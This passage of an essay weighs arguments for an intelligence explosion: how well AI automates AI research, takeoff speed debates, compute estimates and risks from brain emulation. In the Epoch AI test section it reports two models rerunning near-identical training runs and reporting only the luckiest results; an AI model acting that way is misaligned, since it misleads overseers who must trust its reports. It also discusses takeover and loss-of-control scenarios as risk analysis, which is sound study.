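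Yudkowsky replied that the theorem averages over worlds in which the past is no guide to the future. In his example, someone who always gives a coin a 73% chance of heads does very well if the coin has that bias and badly otherwise. Laplace's rule of succession instead bases its prediction on past flips. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). With 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about two-thirds. The rule works for a coin with any bias, and a person is more general still, because a person would also notice if the coin alternated between heads and tails. None of these methods beats guessing in a world of pure chance, but no such world exists. Human learning works for a wider range of problems than octopus learning does, which is why people can walk on the Moon.

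Yudkowsky's argument is stronger, because an intelligence explosion requires only a mind that keeps improving at AI design, not one that can solve every possible problem.

Chollet's other objection is harder to answer. He argued that improving a brain would help only until its environment became the limit. He compared the usual picture of an intelligence explosion to a "brain in jar" that gets more intelligent regardless of its surroundings. Children who grow up without human company do not develop ordinary human abilities, and most of what people know is stored in their culture. His argument is close to Hawkins's view that minds learn by acting in the world.

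Yudkowsky replied that human brains rely on culture because they evolved where other people were always present, which does not show that every mind must rely on it. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without records of human games, and within three days played far better than any human. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can determine the winner as soon as a game ends. AI research is somewhere between Go and medicine in this respect. A computer can score a new training method automatically, but each score takes computing power, and a good score does not always mean that the method will be useful.

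Chollet also argued that civilisation already improves itself, since science produces tools that help scientists, and yet scientific progress has been roughly linear. History supports his argument less than he thought. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer found that for most of the past million years, the larger the world's population was, the faster it grew. More people had more ideas, and better technology fed more people. This was a feedback loop of the kind in the growth model, and it accelerated as long as better technology led to more minds. That pattern ended in the twentieth century, when richer families began having fewer children. Artificial researchers could restart the loop, since their owners could spend the proceeds of their work on more copies.

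### How well AI does AI research

LLMs now offer a direct test of the fourth premise, because AI companies use them to help build their successors. Some of the evidence comes from tests of what AI can do by itself, and the rest comes from measurements of how much it speeds people up.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test of the first sort by Epoch AI. The researchers chose a recent paper by human authors on a training technique called SDPO, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a technique that would do as well. Each model had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access.

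Neither model came close to matching SDPO's improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, but only 15% after accounting for how much the method slowed training. The method also seems to have come from earlier ones that Sol already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the luckiest results. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This behaviour makes an artificial researcher less useful, because a person has to check everything it reports.

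Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper did better, but still did not match it. This suggests that they have trouble both thinking of ideas and carrying out research.

The test was hard, though. Epoch AI chose a successful paper, and most human researchers given the same chips would probably not have invented anything as good. Two failures on one problem are also weak evidence of what would happen if a company ran thousands of attempts and kept the best.

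Kirgis and colleagues used a different method in July 2026, summarised in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. AI as Normal Technology argues that most other tests miss this weakness because they use narrow tasks whose results a computer can check.

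The weakness may extend beyond research. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

AI is nevertheless speeding up research that people direct. From August to October 2026, staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of test scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident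 that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. When METR included other developers' models, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. An index of test scores has no natural unit, so "twice as fast" depends partly on how the index is built. Most of the tests also have clear right answers.

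These findings are compatible with the failures in the Epoch AI and Kirgis tests. AI can write the code and run the experiments while people choose which ideas to pursue, and a team that works this way gets faster even if the AI never produces a good idea. A 1.7-fold speed-up from AI means that each advance takes about 41% less time. By Amdahl's law, the work that AI cannot help with limits the total speed-up. If human judgment accounted for a quarter of the original time and AI could not help with it, progress could never become more than four times faster. The loop in the growth model closes only if AI takes over nearly all of the work, including the choice of ideas.

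By a crude count, Anthropic has not yet reached Bostrom's crossover either. If people alone would progress at a pace of 1 and AI has raised that to 1.7, AI contributes 0.7 of the total, a little less than half.

### Forecasts from the acceleration

METR's estimate changed several forecasters' minds. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had hardly changed. Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the forecast dates much earlier. All of the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only artificial researchers than the world's best human ones without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance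 that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

The forecasters calculate that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times faster. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4%. They stress that making progress 1.7 times faster is a much bigger change than making researchers 1.7 times as productive. For example, if labour and computing power contribute equally to research and neither is a strict bottleneck, labour would have to increase 2.9 times to produce that speed-up.

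They tried several ways of extrapolating:

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| A straight line through the recent rate of progress in choosing good research | July or September 2027 |
| The share of research tasks that Anthropic reports having automated | Late 2027 |
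| Employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent because they all start from the past year's data, most of it from one company. A large error in METR's estimate would move several of the dates together. The full model gives later dates when the forecasters add an estimate of a 1.2-times speed-up in May 2026, because a typical run that reached 1.7 in November would have been growing faster than that.

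Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on r, which METR did not measure. A single speed-up shows that AI helps with research, as the fourth premise requires. The returns would be high enough for an explosion only if the speed-up kept growing as the remaining problems got harder. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But AI companies are still adding chips quickly, so nobody has yet seen how fast artificial researchers would improve AI with a fixed supply of computing power.

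Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. To help measure them, Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. If the ratings for choosing problems and judging results rose as quickly as those for coding, that would be better evidence for the fourth premise than any increase in the amount of code.

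The AI Futures Project's dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Its forecasters want companies to slow it substantially, starting with an industry-wide pause. Such a slowdown would be a motivational obstacle, the kind Chalmers thought most likely to prevent an explosion.

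## Would the change be sudden?

The fifth premise is that the change would be fast or sudden. People who argue about this are often answering different questions. Some ask whether AI's abilities would jump above their earlier trend, some ask how much time would pass between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence, and others ask whether one project would get far ahead of the rest.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the previous rate of progress. By that measure, chess programs jumped ahead by a bit over five years in 2007.

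A takeoff can be short without any sudden jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this with the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still too steep to ski down. Tom Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Bostrom would call that a moderate takeoff, since he uses "slow" for decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days.

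How much a lead matters depends on the pace of takeoff. A project six months ahead of its rivals has a small advantage if takeoff lasts ten years, but if takeoff lasts six months, the project could complete it before its rivals begin theirs.

### Christiano's economic test

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output (the total value of everything people produce) doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would mean growth of 19% a year over those four years, about six times the present rate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

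He expects a slow change because developers will probably build a slightly worse AI before an incredibly intelligent one, and the slightly worse AI would change the world almost as much. Economic history gives this view some support. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found only one clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a probable one in the preceding six thousand years.

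However, *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve smoothly and still produce a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, because AI may be too small a part of the economy to affect total output much until late. Suppose AI produces 0.1% of world output and everything else grows by 3% a year. If AI's part triples every year, world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so takeoff is slow. If AI's part quadruples every year, world output grows by only about two-thirds over the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, so takeoff is fast, even though AI's growth rate never changed.

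Yudkowsky objected that AI might hardly affect output before a superintelligence abruptly killed everyone (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until then, because regulation would keep weaker systems from having much effect. For example, researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, but approval takes far longer, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save almost no time.

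World output has not yet doubled in four years, let alone in one, so the test has no result yet. The test is a good measure of how much warning the economy would provide, but a poor measure of how smoothly AI itself is improving.

### How often technologies jump

Large jumps are unusual in the history of technology. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported on 37 technological trends and found ten events that each clearly added more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and five more that each clearly added between ten and a hundred years. These counts probably overstate how common jumps are in technology generally, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them, as AI Impacts (2019) acknowledges.

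The number of sudden jumps also depends on how strictly one defines them. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* found a jump of at least ten years' progress in 20 of 38 trends, but many of those trends were too uneven to show what normal progress would have been.

Some of the clear cases of sudden change resemble what people fear from AI. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. They relied on a newly discovered source of energy, and a chain reaction does not start below a critical mass.

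A threshold can also turn steady progress into a jump. Aeroplanes got faster and flew further every year, but they could not compete with ships across the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When two pilots managed it in 1919, they crossed about four times faster than the best liner. Steady progress in AI might likewise cause a sudden change if companies could not use it for some job until it could do the whole job without help.

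Yudkowsky's favourite precedent for a sudden change is human evolution. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" that humans have, but far less than 10% of the effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas AI developers would make even a chimpanzee-level system as useful as they could. Cannell attributes the human leap to language, which let people pass on what they had learned, and thinks such a leap could happen only once.

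LLM development has so far gone more as Christiano expected. LLMs became useful while still much worse than people at most jobs, and companies then spent heavily on improving them. But evolution produced a small change in design that brought a very wide range of new abilities, and nobody has shown that AI developers could not find a similar one.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden takeoff

In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), Steven Byrnes expects a jump in AI capabilities, a very short takeoff and a small group that gets far ahead. He thinks this will come from brain-like AGI rather than LLMs, probably in 5 to 25 years. He makes clear that his numbers are guesses, each with a different basis.

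Byrnes starts from the claim that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which the human cortex has and LLMs lack. He bases this mostly on his view that the cortex is a nearly uniform learning algorithm. He adds that the same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets. A person who wants to learn industrial design can learn it, and a brain-like AGI could do the same without engineers first adapting it to the job. He also believes that LLMs will never become superintelligent, but he does not argue for this in the post and admits he could be wrong.

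If such a simple and valuable algorithm exists, someone should perhaps have found it already. Byrnes answers that good ideas sometimes go unnoticed for years, as wheels on suitcases did. He also cited the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had then proved despite a million-dollar prize, and said its proof need not be complicated. The only known proof runs to 17 million lines, so for now the hypothesis is a poor example of an overlooked simple idea.

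Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming chip could run a human-level AGI at human speed, and could also train it from scratch. Training would take about 2 × 10²² operations, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. That is about 5 × 10¹³ operations a second over the 117,000 hours that a person is awake by age 20. Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain is 20 times higher, though his range extends down to 10¹³. The guess rests on Byrnes's opinions about what the brain computes, which nobody can test without a working theory of the cortex.

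He expects researchers to use roughly ten H100s, which would finish the training in about three weeks at 10¹⁵ operations a second each. A single gaming chip might take many months.

He then estimates that only 0 to 30 person-years of research separate the first impressive brain-like system from superintelligence. By "impressive" he means, for example, that it helps with AI research or creates large new business opportunities. By his account, *AI 2027* forecasts millions of person-years between the same two points for LLMs.

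This estimate rests partly on the simple core and partly on a difference in how the systems learn. LLMs start by imitating human text. This quickly makes them useful, but Byrnes thinks it leaves them unable to go far beyond what people already know. A brain-like AGI would have to work things out for itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. AlphaZero needed a lot of training to reach the level of a skilled human, but he says it then took very little more work to go far past it.

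Byrnes infers that takeoff would last from zero to two years. At the low end, a single training run might produce the first impressive system and bring it to superintelligence, perhaps within the same week. At the high end, 15 researchers would need two years to do 30 person-years of work. Developers who deliberately slowed down might add months, but he doubts they would add years.

None of this requires recursive self-improvement. In Bostrom's terms, Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be so low that an ordinary research team would be enough. AIs doing research might shorten the last part of takeoff, but most of the change would already have happened by then. If he is right, the fifth premise could be true even if the fourth, that better brains are better at designing brains, were false.

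### What could slow the last steps

Byrnes challenges anyone who expects a gradual takeoff to name a bottleneck that would let a brain-like system do impressive things but still keep it from superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of work. People often answer that developers would use extra speed, size and copying early, to make up for the system's weaknesses. Byrnes agrees that an easy improvement would come early, but says that not every improvement can be easy, because a gradual takeoff requires something to be slow.

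Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied to the post that computation would be a bottleneck. He thinks the first versions might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, and that researchers would need a long time to make them as efficient as a brain. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone would use a large cluster of chips to train a system that could automate much of AI research.

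Byrnes's figures make this plausible. A version 1,000 times less efficient than the one he imagines would need about as much computation as GPT-4 did. At the price one commenter gave in 2025, $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ operations, that computation would cost around $13 million, compared with about $13,000 for the efficient version. Many companies could afford the less efficient version, and they would have good reason to build it first if it worked even moderately well.

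Greenblatt also disputes the lesson drawn from AlphaZero. Go programs took years to pass through the range of human ability. He estimates that each tenfold increase in computation raised AlphaZero's skill by two to four human standard deviations, so going from a skilled player to far above the best would take 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI that matches top humans more generally, he expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation, unless the algorithms also improved.

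Another commenter suggested that the brain might depend on about 20 separate innovations, each of which must have been useful when it evolved. Researchers who found a few of them might build a very expensive AGI, or one no better than an unskilled worker, and then need years to find the rest. The takeoff would then be gradual even if each innovation were simple.

But engineers don't have to find the parts in the order that evolution did. As someone else replied, if you copied a modern steam engine piece by piece, your copy might not run until you added the last piece, even though people had developed the engine from simpler ones that worked. Researchers copying the brain might likewise have nothing useful until they were almost finished.

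Byrnes adds that once people understood in broad outline how the brain works things out, they could get the details from about 100,000 existing papers, which he calls a "neuroscience overhang". An engineer who got stuck could look up how the brain solves the problem. Greenblatt considers this possible but unlikely, especially before AI can automate AI research. The long struggle to simulate the worm is a discouraging precedent. Byrnes could fairly answer that no one yet has the theory needed to make sense of the details, but a theory alone would not supply the missing data on chemical signals.

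Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagree about mixing a brain-like algorithm with LLM methods. Greenblatt expects developers to train early versions on large amounts of human text, which would make them useful sooner and the takeoff more gradual. Byrnes thinks imitation would interfere with learning, just as a person who hears a remark she doesn't understand would learn less by repeating it than by asking what it means. Developers would presumably try both approaches, and the new method would start earning money early if just one mixture worked better than an ordinary LLM.

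### How LLMs improved

The history of LLMs gives some evidence about how much work a new kind of AI needs after someone has the main idea. A new method could overtake everything else quickly if researchers soon get close to the best it can do, but progress should be gradual if that takes thousands of small improvements.

Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every eight months, which means it falls by a factor of about 4,000 over eight years. Usual figures like this suggest a great many improvements, but Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that this is misleading. The Transformer, the network design behind modern LLMs, was a major advance in 2017, but he thinks later changes to the core learning algorithm have made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018.

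He relies mainly on experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. According to MIT FutureTech's summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the innovations they tested gave small gains, totalling less than tenfold. Most of the estimated progress came from a few innovations, such as the Transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. As companies train larger models, they benefit more from the Transformer each year, even if nobody improves it.

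Better data accounts for much of the rest, according to Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though Millidge offers this from experience and gives no detailed evidence. As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold drop. Byrnes suggests it might break down like this:

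| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithm | 5 |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |
| All together | 600 |

He chose these factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. He concludes that people soon get near the limit of what a given method can do with the available data and hardware. He thinks brain-like AGI would get there even faster, because it would not depend on training data and would need so little computation that researchers could test ideas quickly.

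That conclusion seems too strong. Even if the core algorithm changed little, developers needed years of work on data, hardware and further training to turn the Transformer into a useful product. Byrnes himself counts five years between the first LLMs in 2018 and GPT-4. He says much of that time went into building data centres and training experts, which developers of a later method would not have to wait for. But an algorithm whose advantage grows with scale might look unimpressive in small experiments, and its developers would have to raise money for larger ones before anyone knew how good it was.

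Reasoning models, a more recent innovation, also sped up progress without an obvious jump. They are LLMs trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves with past data on four measures of AI ability. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three, which it attributes to reasoning models.

### Cannell's case for gradual progress

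Cannell considers an intelligence explosion within days or hours "possible but unlikely". He agrees with Byrnes that programmers soon reach the limits of their hardware. No programmer, however clever, could get a modern game to run on a 1970s Atari. Each new games console made new things possible, and programmers found nearly everything it could do within a few years.

Cannell draws the opposite conclusion about AI from this. He thinks evolution and AI researchers have separately arrived at the same general solution, large neural networks that learn to predict the world, so a far better design probably doesn't exist. Byrnes thinks the cortex uses an algorithm that nobody has discovered. They agree that software improves quickly until it reaches its limit, but disagree about whether today's AI is already the right kind of software. LLMs' recent successes support Cannell's view, but people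 need little data to learn, which supports Byrnes's.

Without a much better design, an AI could improve itself quickly only by using far more hardware. Cannell estimated in 2023 that training a human-level AI would take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations, and that each further level would take ten times as many. The world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips, which could together perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in a week. If the human level took 10²⁶ operations, the chips could not reach the next level in a week. If it took only 10²⁴, they might get through three levels.

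This limit has weakened since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the total tripled in 2025. If the total tripled again in 2026, it is now equivalent to about 45 million H100s. By Cannell's method, a week of computing on all of these chips would be enough for two levels above human on his higher estimate and four on his lower one.

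But no project could use all those chips. Cannell guessed that only about a tenth would be available to rent and doubted that an AI could train efficiently on machines scattered around the world. New chips take months or years to arrive. He also argued that each year of ordinary progress makes a sudden takeover harder, because people have better AI to help them.

A change that is gradual in his sense could still be very fast. One commenter on his post accepted that new hardware would arrive slowly, but expected software alone to bring a hundredfold improvement in 6 to 12 months.

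### If LLMs get there first

Byrnes predicted in 2025 that LLMs would remain a "mundane productivity enhancer", like code editors or Google, and would not become researchers. The second prediction has held so far, since AI agents still fail at open-ended research when they work alone. But the estimated 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic is hard to reconcile with "mundane". LLMs have also helped solve famous open problems in mathematics, so imitating human text at the start of training did not limit them to what people already knew.

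Progress in LLMs affects how sudden the change would be, even if Byrnes is right that a better kind of AI exists. He measures takeoff from when the new system does impressive things that LLMs cannot. As LLMs improve, a new system must be more capable before anyone notices it, which leaves less work between that point and superintelligence. Takeoff would then look shorter, but the jump above existing AI would be smaller.

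LLMs might also find the new algorithm themselves. Byrnes doubts they will, but says that if they did, he would still worry mainly about what happened afterward. Thousands of capable AI agents could read the neuroscience papers and test ideas much faster than a small human team, so the last steps might take even less time than he expects. But the discovery would probably come from a large company with many rivals close behind, and AI research would have been visibly accelerating for some time beforehand.

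### How many minds could run on the first day

A new kind of mind could spread quickly if enough chips already existed to run it. The number of minds that could run at once depends mostly on how many chips each one needs.

If one gaming chip can run a mind at human speed, as Byrnes assumes, an H100 certainly could too. The 15 million H100-equivalents of January 2026 could then run at least 15 million minds, and 45 million could run at least 45 million. Byrnes expects there to be enough chips for hundreds of millions, which could be right if each AI chip ran several minds or if gaming chips also counted.

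Cannell's figures imply that each mind would need far more hardware, about 100 AI chips. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second, each of which needs access to memory, while one chip manages only about 10¹² memory operations a second. A commenter on Byrnes's post gave a figure of 5,000 chips, but it came from a chatbot and the commenter had not checked it, so it serves here only as a pessimistic case.

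The table assumes 45 million chips and a project that controls a tenth of them. Each mind works around the clock, or 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 2,000 for a human employee. The last column shows how long the project's minds would take to do a million person-years of research, roughly the scale that Byrnes attributes to *AI 2027*:

| Chips per mind | Minds on all the chips | Minds on a tenth of them | Time for a million person-years |
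|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Byrnes) | 45 million | 4.5 million | 19 days |
| 100 (from Cannell's figures) | 450,000 | 45,000 | 5 years |
| 5,000 (unchecked) | 9,000 | 900 | 250 years |

If only 30 person-years of work remained, even the 900 minds in the bottom row could do it in three days. A sudden takeoff therefore doesn't require both of Byrnes's guesses to be right. It could happen if minds took few resources to run, because many of them could then do a great deal of work quickly, or if so little work remained that a few minds could finish it.

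The table gives the shortest possible times, because it assumes the minds can divide the work perfectly and never wait for an experiment. Experiments would also need some of the same chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines an H100-equivalent by arithmetic speed alone, so if memory is the limit, the total may overstate how many minds the chips could run. Copies of a single mind would need fewer chips than the middle row suggests, because they can share what a chip fetches from memory.

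Even if millions of artificial brains could run on the first day, the change would be sudden only if they were much better than the AI they replaced. AI Impacts notes that people can copy almost any software as soon as they have written it, but a new audio player causes no upheaval because it replaces a slightly worse one already on every computer. Artificial brains would also replace existing AI, since many of the world's AI chips were already running capable LLMs by late 2026.

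### Whether one project would pull ahead

The leading AI companies are now close in ability. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first on an index of overall ability but did not lead in software engineering. Several companies also have the hardware to compete. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, five of them owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025.

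Rivals can also usually catch up using less computation than the leader did. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computation needed to match an existing ability falls by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how one averages the data. It forecast a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. At a factor of 20, a rival six months behind would need less than a quarter of the computation the leader used.

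A six-month lead matters more when the leader is improving quickly, because rivals who match its earlier systems may still be far behind. During a smooth takeoff that lasted several years, rivals six months behind would probably have systems only somewhat worse than the best. In Byrnes's scenario, six months might be enough to go from an obscure experiment to superintelligence. He thinks tens of thousands of groups could afford to use the method once it became known, so the first group's advantage would depend on keeping it secret long enough to finish.

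## What the answers mean for catastrophic risk

A group that reached superintelligence months before its rivals could gain power over everyone else, or lose control of the system it had built. Either could end in catastrophe, meaning that most people die or permanently lose any say in their future. The danger depends partly on what kind of artificial brain comes first and how much computing power it needs, which affects how many groups could build one and whether a government would notice.

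### If emulations of people come first

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, asked what would happen if engineers learned to emulate brains before they could design intelligent software. Human skill would still be valuable, so emulating skilled people would be lucrative.

His example is a contract lawyer who has become an emulation. She agrees to be copied if she thinks the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. The copy can start work at once, and can borrow money for its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. As long as contract lawyers earn more than a copy needs, someone can profit from making another. Wages therefore fall to the least that any capable emulated lawyer will accept. Most other lawyers lose their jobs, and many of those still working are copies of a single person.

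The same would happen in other professions, because lenders could finance the training of copies. Hanson expected total wealth to rise, so people who owned enough shares or property could stop working and still get richer. People who had only their labour to sell would need help, and he suggested paying for it by taxing copies rather than banning them.

Copying would also select for certain values. Lenders would prefer to fund copies of capable people who would work hard for very little pay, and these copies would soon make up most of the population. Emulations that thought of deletion as no worse than forgetting a party could take on ventures that would probably fail, so they would spread too. Hanson expected that in the long run selection would favour whatever values earned a family of copies the most money to spend on further copies.

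He thought emulations were unlikely to seize power by force if they lived and worked among other people. He wrote that short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he warned against banishing emulations or treating them as property. This is sensible advice, but the comparison is limited because emulations could think 1,000 times faster than other people and double their numbers in a week. One commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* expects enhanced emulations to become far more powerful than everyone else, and points out that very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well.

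The change could be abrupt, because a small gain in accuracy might turn an emulation that goes mad into one that can do a job. Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* quotes a debate in which Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that crossing this threshold would cause a "centralized economic shock". Hanson also argued that delaying emulation would make the shock worse, because computers would be cheaper by then and the first few emulations could run faster and make more copies.

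All this depends on emulations being cheap. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that each would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, mostly to hold the state of 170 trillion synapses in memory. Running one would cost $40,000 an hour by a central estimate. Since its top speed would be about five times a human's, the equivalent of an hour of human work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. If the price of computing halved every two years, emulations would take 10 to 15 years to become as cheap as people.

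The need to synchronize the chips limits the simulation's speed. The simulation advances a tenth of a millisecond at a time, and every chip must finish one step before any can start the next. At five times human speed, each step can take no more than 20 microseconds. At ten times human speed, the limit would be 10 microseconds, but the calculations alone take about 11, so reaching that speed would require more chips or a simpler model.

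A simpler model might be enough. Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain is several hundred times lower than the memo's figure for an emulation. If engineers could leave out most of the biological detail, Hanson's economy could start much sooner.

### Whether a copied person would stay safe

The main safety argument for emulations is that they would start with human values, which nobody knows how to program into a machine. Although *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues against the research, it describes a true emulation as "aligned or mostly-aligned", meaning that the emulation would want roughly what people want. Such an emulation might make itself more intelligent and then prevent anyone from building a more dangerous AI. But it would have enormous power and little connection to the rest of humanity.

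An emulation might not keep its original values. Common drugs change people's moods and memories, and changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how they think. According to the memo, small errors in modelling how synapses change could therefore produce someone "effectively drunk or insane". Such errors might take weeks to appear.

Making an emulation smarter would change it far more than a drug changes a person. Engineers who improved it by trial and error would keep the edits that raised its test scores, but a mathematics test would not reveal that the emulation had stopped caring about other people. Hanson's lenders could change the population's values without editing anyone, by choosing which emulations to copy. Starting with human values is an advantage, but each edit or round of selection could weaken them.

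### If partial knowledge of the brain comes first

Bostrom doubts that research on emulation would lead to emulation first. In a passage from *Superintelligence* quoted in *brain emulation*, he warns that it may instead produce "neuromorphic artificial intelligence", by which he means AGI that imitates some of the cortex's organisation without reproducing a brain faithfully, whatever chips it runs on. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he wrote that even a crude emulation with a distorted, roughly human mind would probably come later than neuromorphic AI. *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a reader's notes on his book, quotes him as saying that AI would probably arrive before emulation even if emulation advanced quickly.

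The danger is that engineers could copy the brain's ability to learn without copying what makes people care about one another. Steven Byrnes explains why this is likely in the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. If the cortex is as uniform as he believes, researchers could work out its learning algorithm from a small piece. But innate drives such as loneliness and compassion depend on a few thousand distinct groups of neurons elsewhere in the brain. Researchers carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year, so at that rate characterising them all would take centuries.

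A brain-like AGI would therefore need substitutes for most of these drives, and its builders might choose whichever ones made it most useful. It could learn as well as a person without having a person's reasons to be kind. If Byrnes is wrong that the cortex is uniform, the learning algorithm could take much longer to find, which would leave more time to study the drives.

Investors are already funding AI that learns or uses energy more like the brain does. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes Flourish's plan to build brain-inspired models that need much less power than LLMs. Flapping Airplanes, which hopes to match people's ability to learn from little data, raised another $1 billion in October, according to Stanciuc's *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (2026). Spending on emulation itself is much smaller, in the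 low tens of millions of dollars a year according to the memo.

### If LLMs become superintelligent before either

LLMs may reach AGI before either kind of artificial brain is built. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, but human emulation no earlier than the mid-2040s. The AI Futures Project predicts AGI much earlier.

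A superintelligence could speed up emulation, but the biological steps would still take months. Neurons grown in a laboratory need one to three months to mature before anyone can measure how they change. Researchers would want to emulate at least one mouse before destroying a human brain to scan it, and preparing and scanning the human brain would take another two to four months. The memo estimates about six months in total if everything works the first time and funding is unlimited, and more realistically over a year. By then, people would already have made the most dangerous decisions about superintelligence.

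LLMs have learned a great deal about human values from human writing, so the memo argues that studying an emulation would add little. But a model can know what people want without doing it. In Epoch AI's research test, for example, Claude Fable 5 looked for results that were good only by chance.

Developers can record every signal inside an LLM and test it far more thoroughly than they could test a person. The memo concludes that an emulation would not obviously be more trustworthy than an LLM. This comparison may be too generous to LLMs because, as one commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* points out, researchers can already see all of a model's activity without understanding how it thinks.

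### Does emulation research make people safer?

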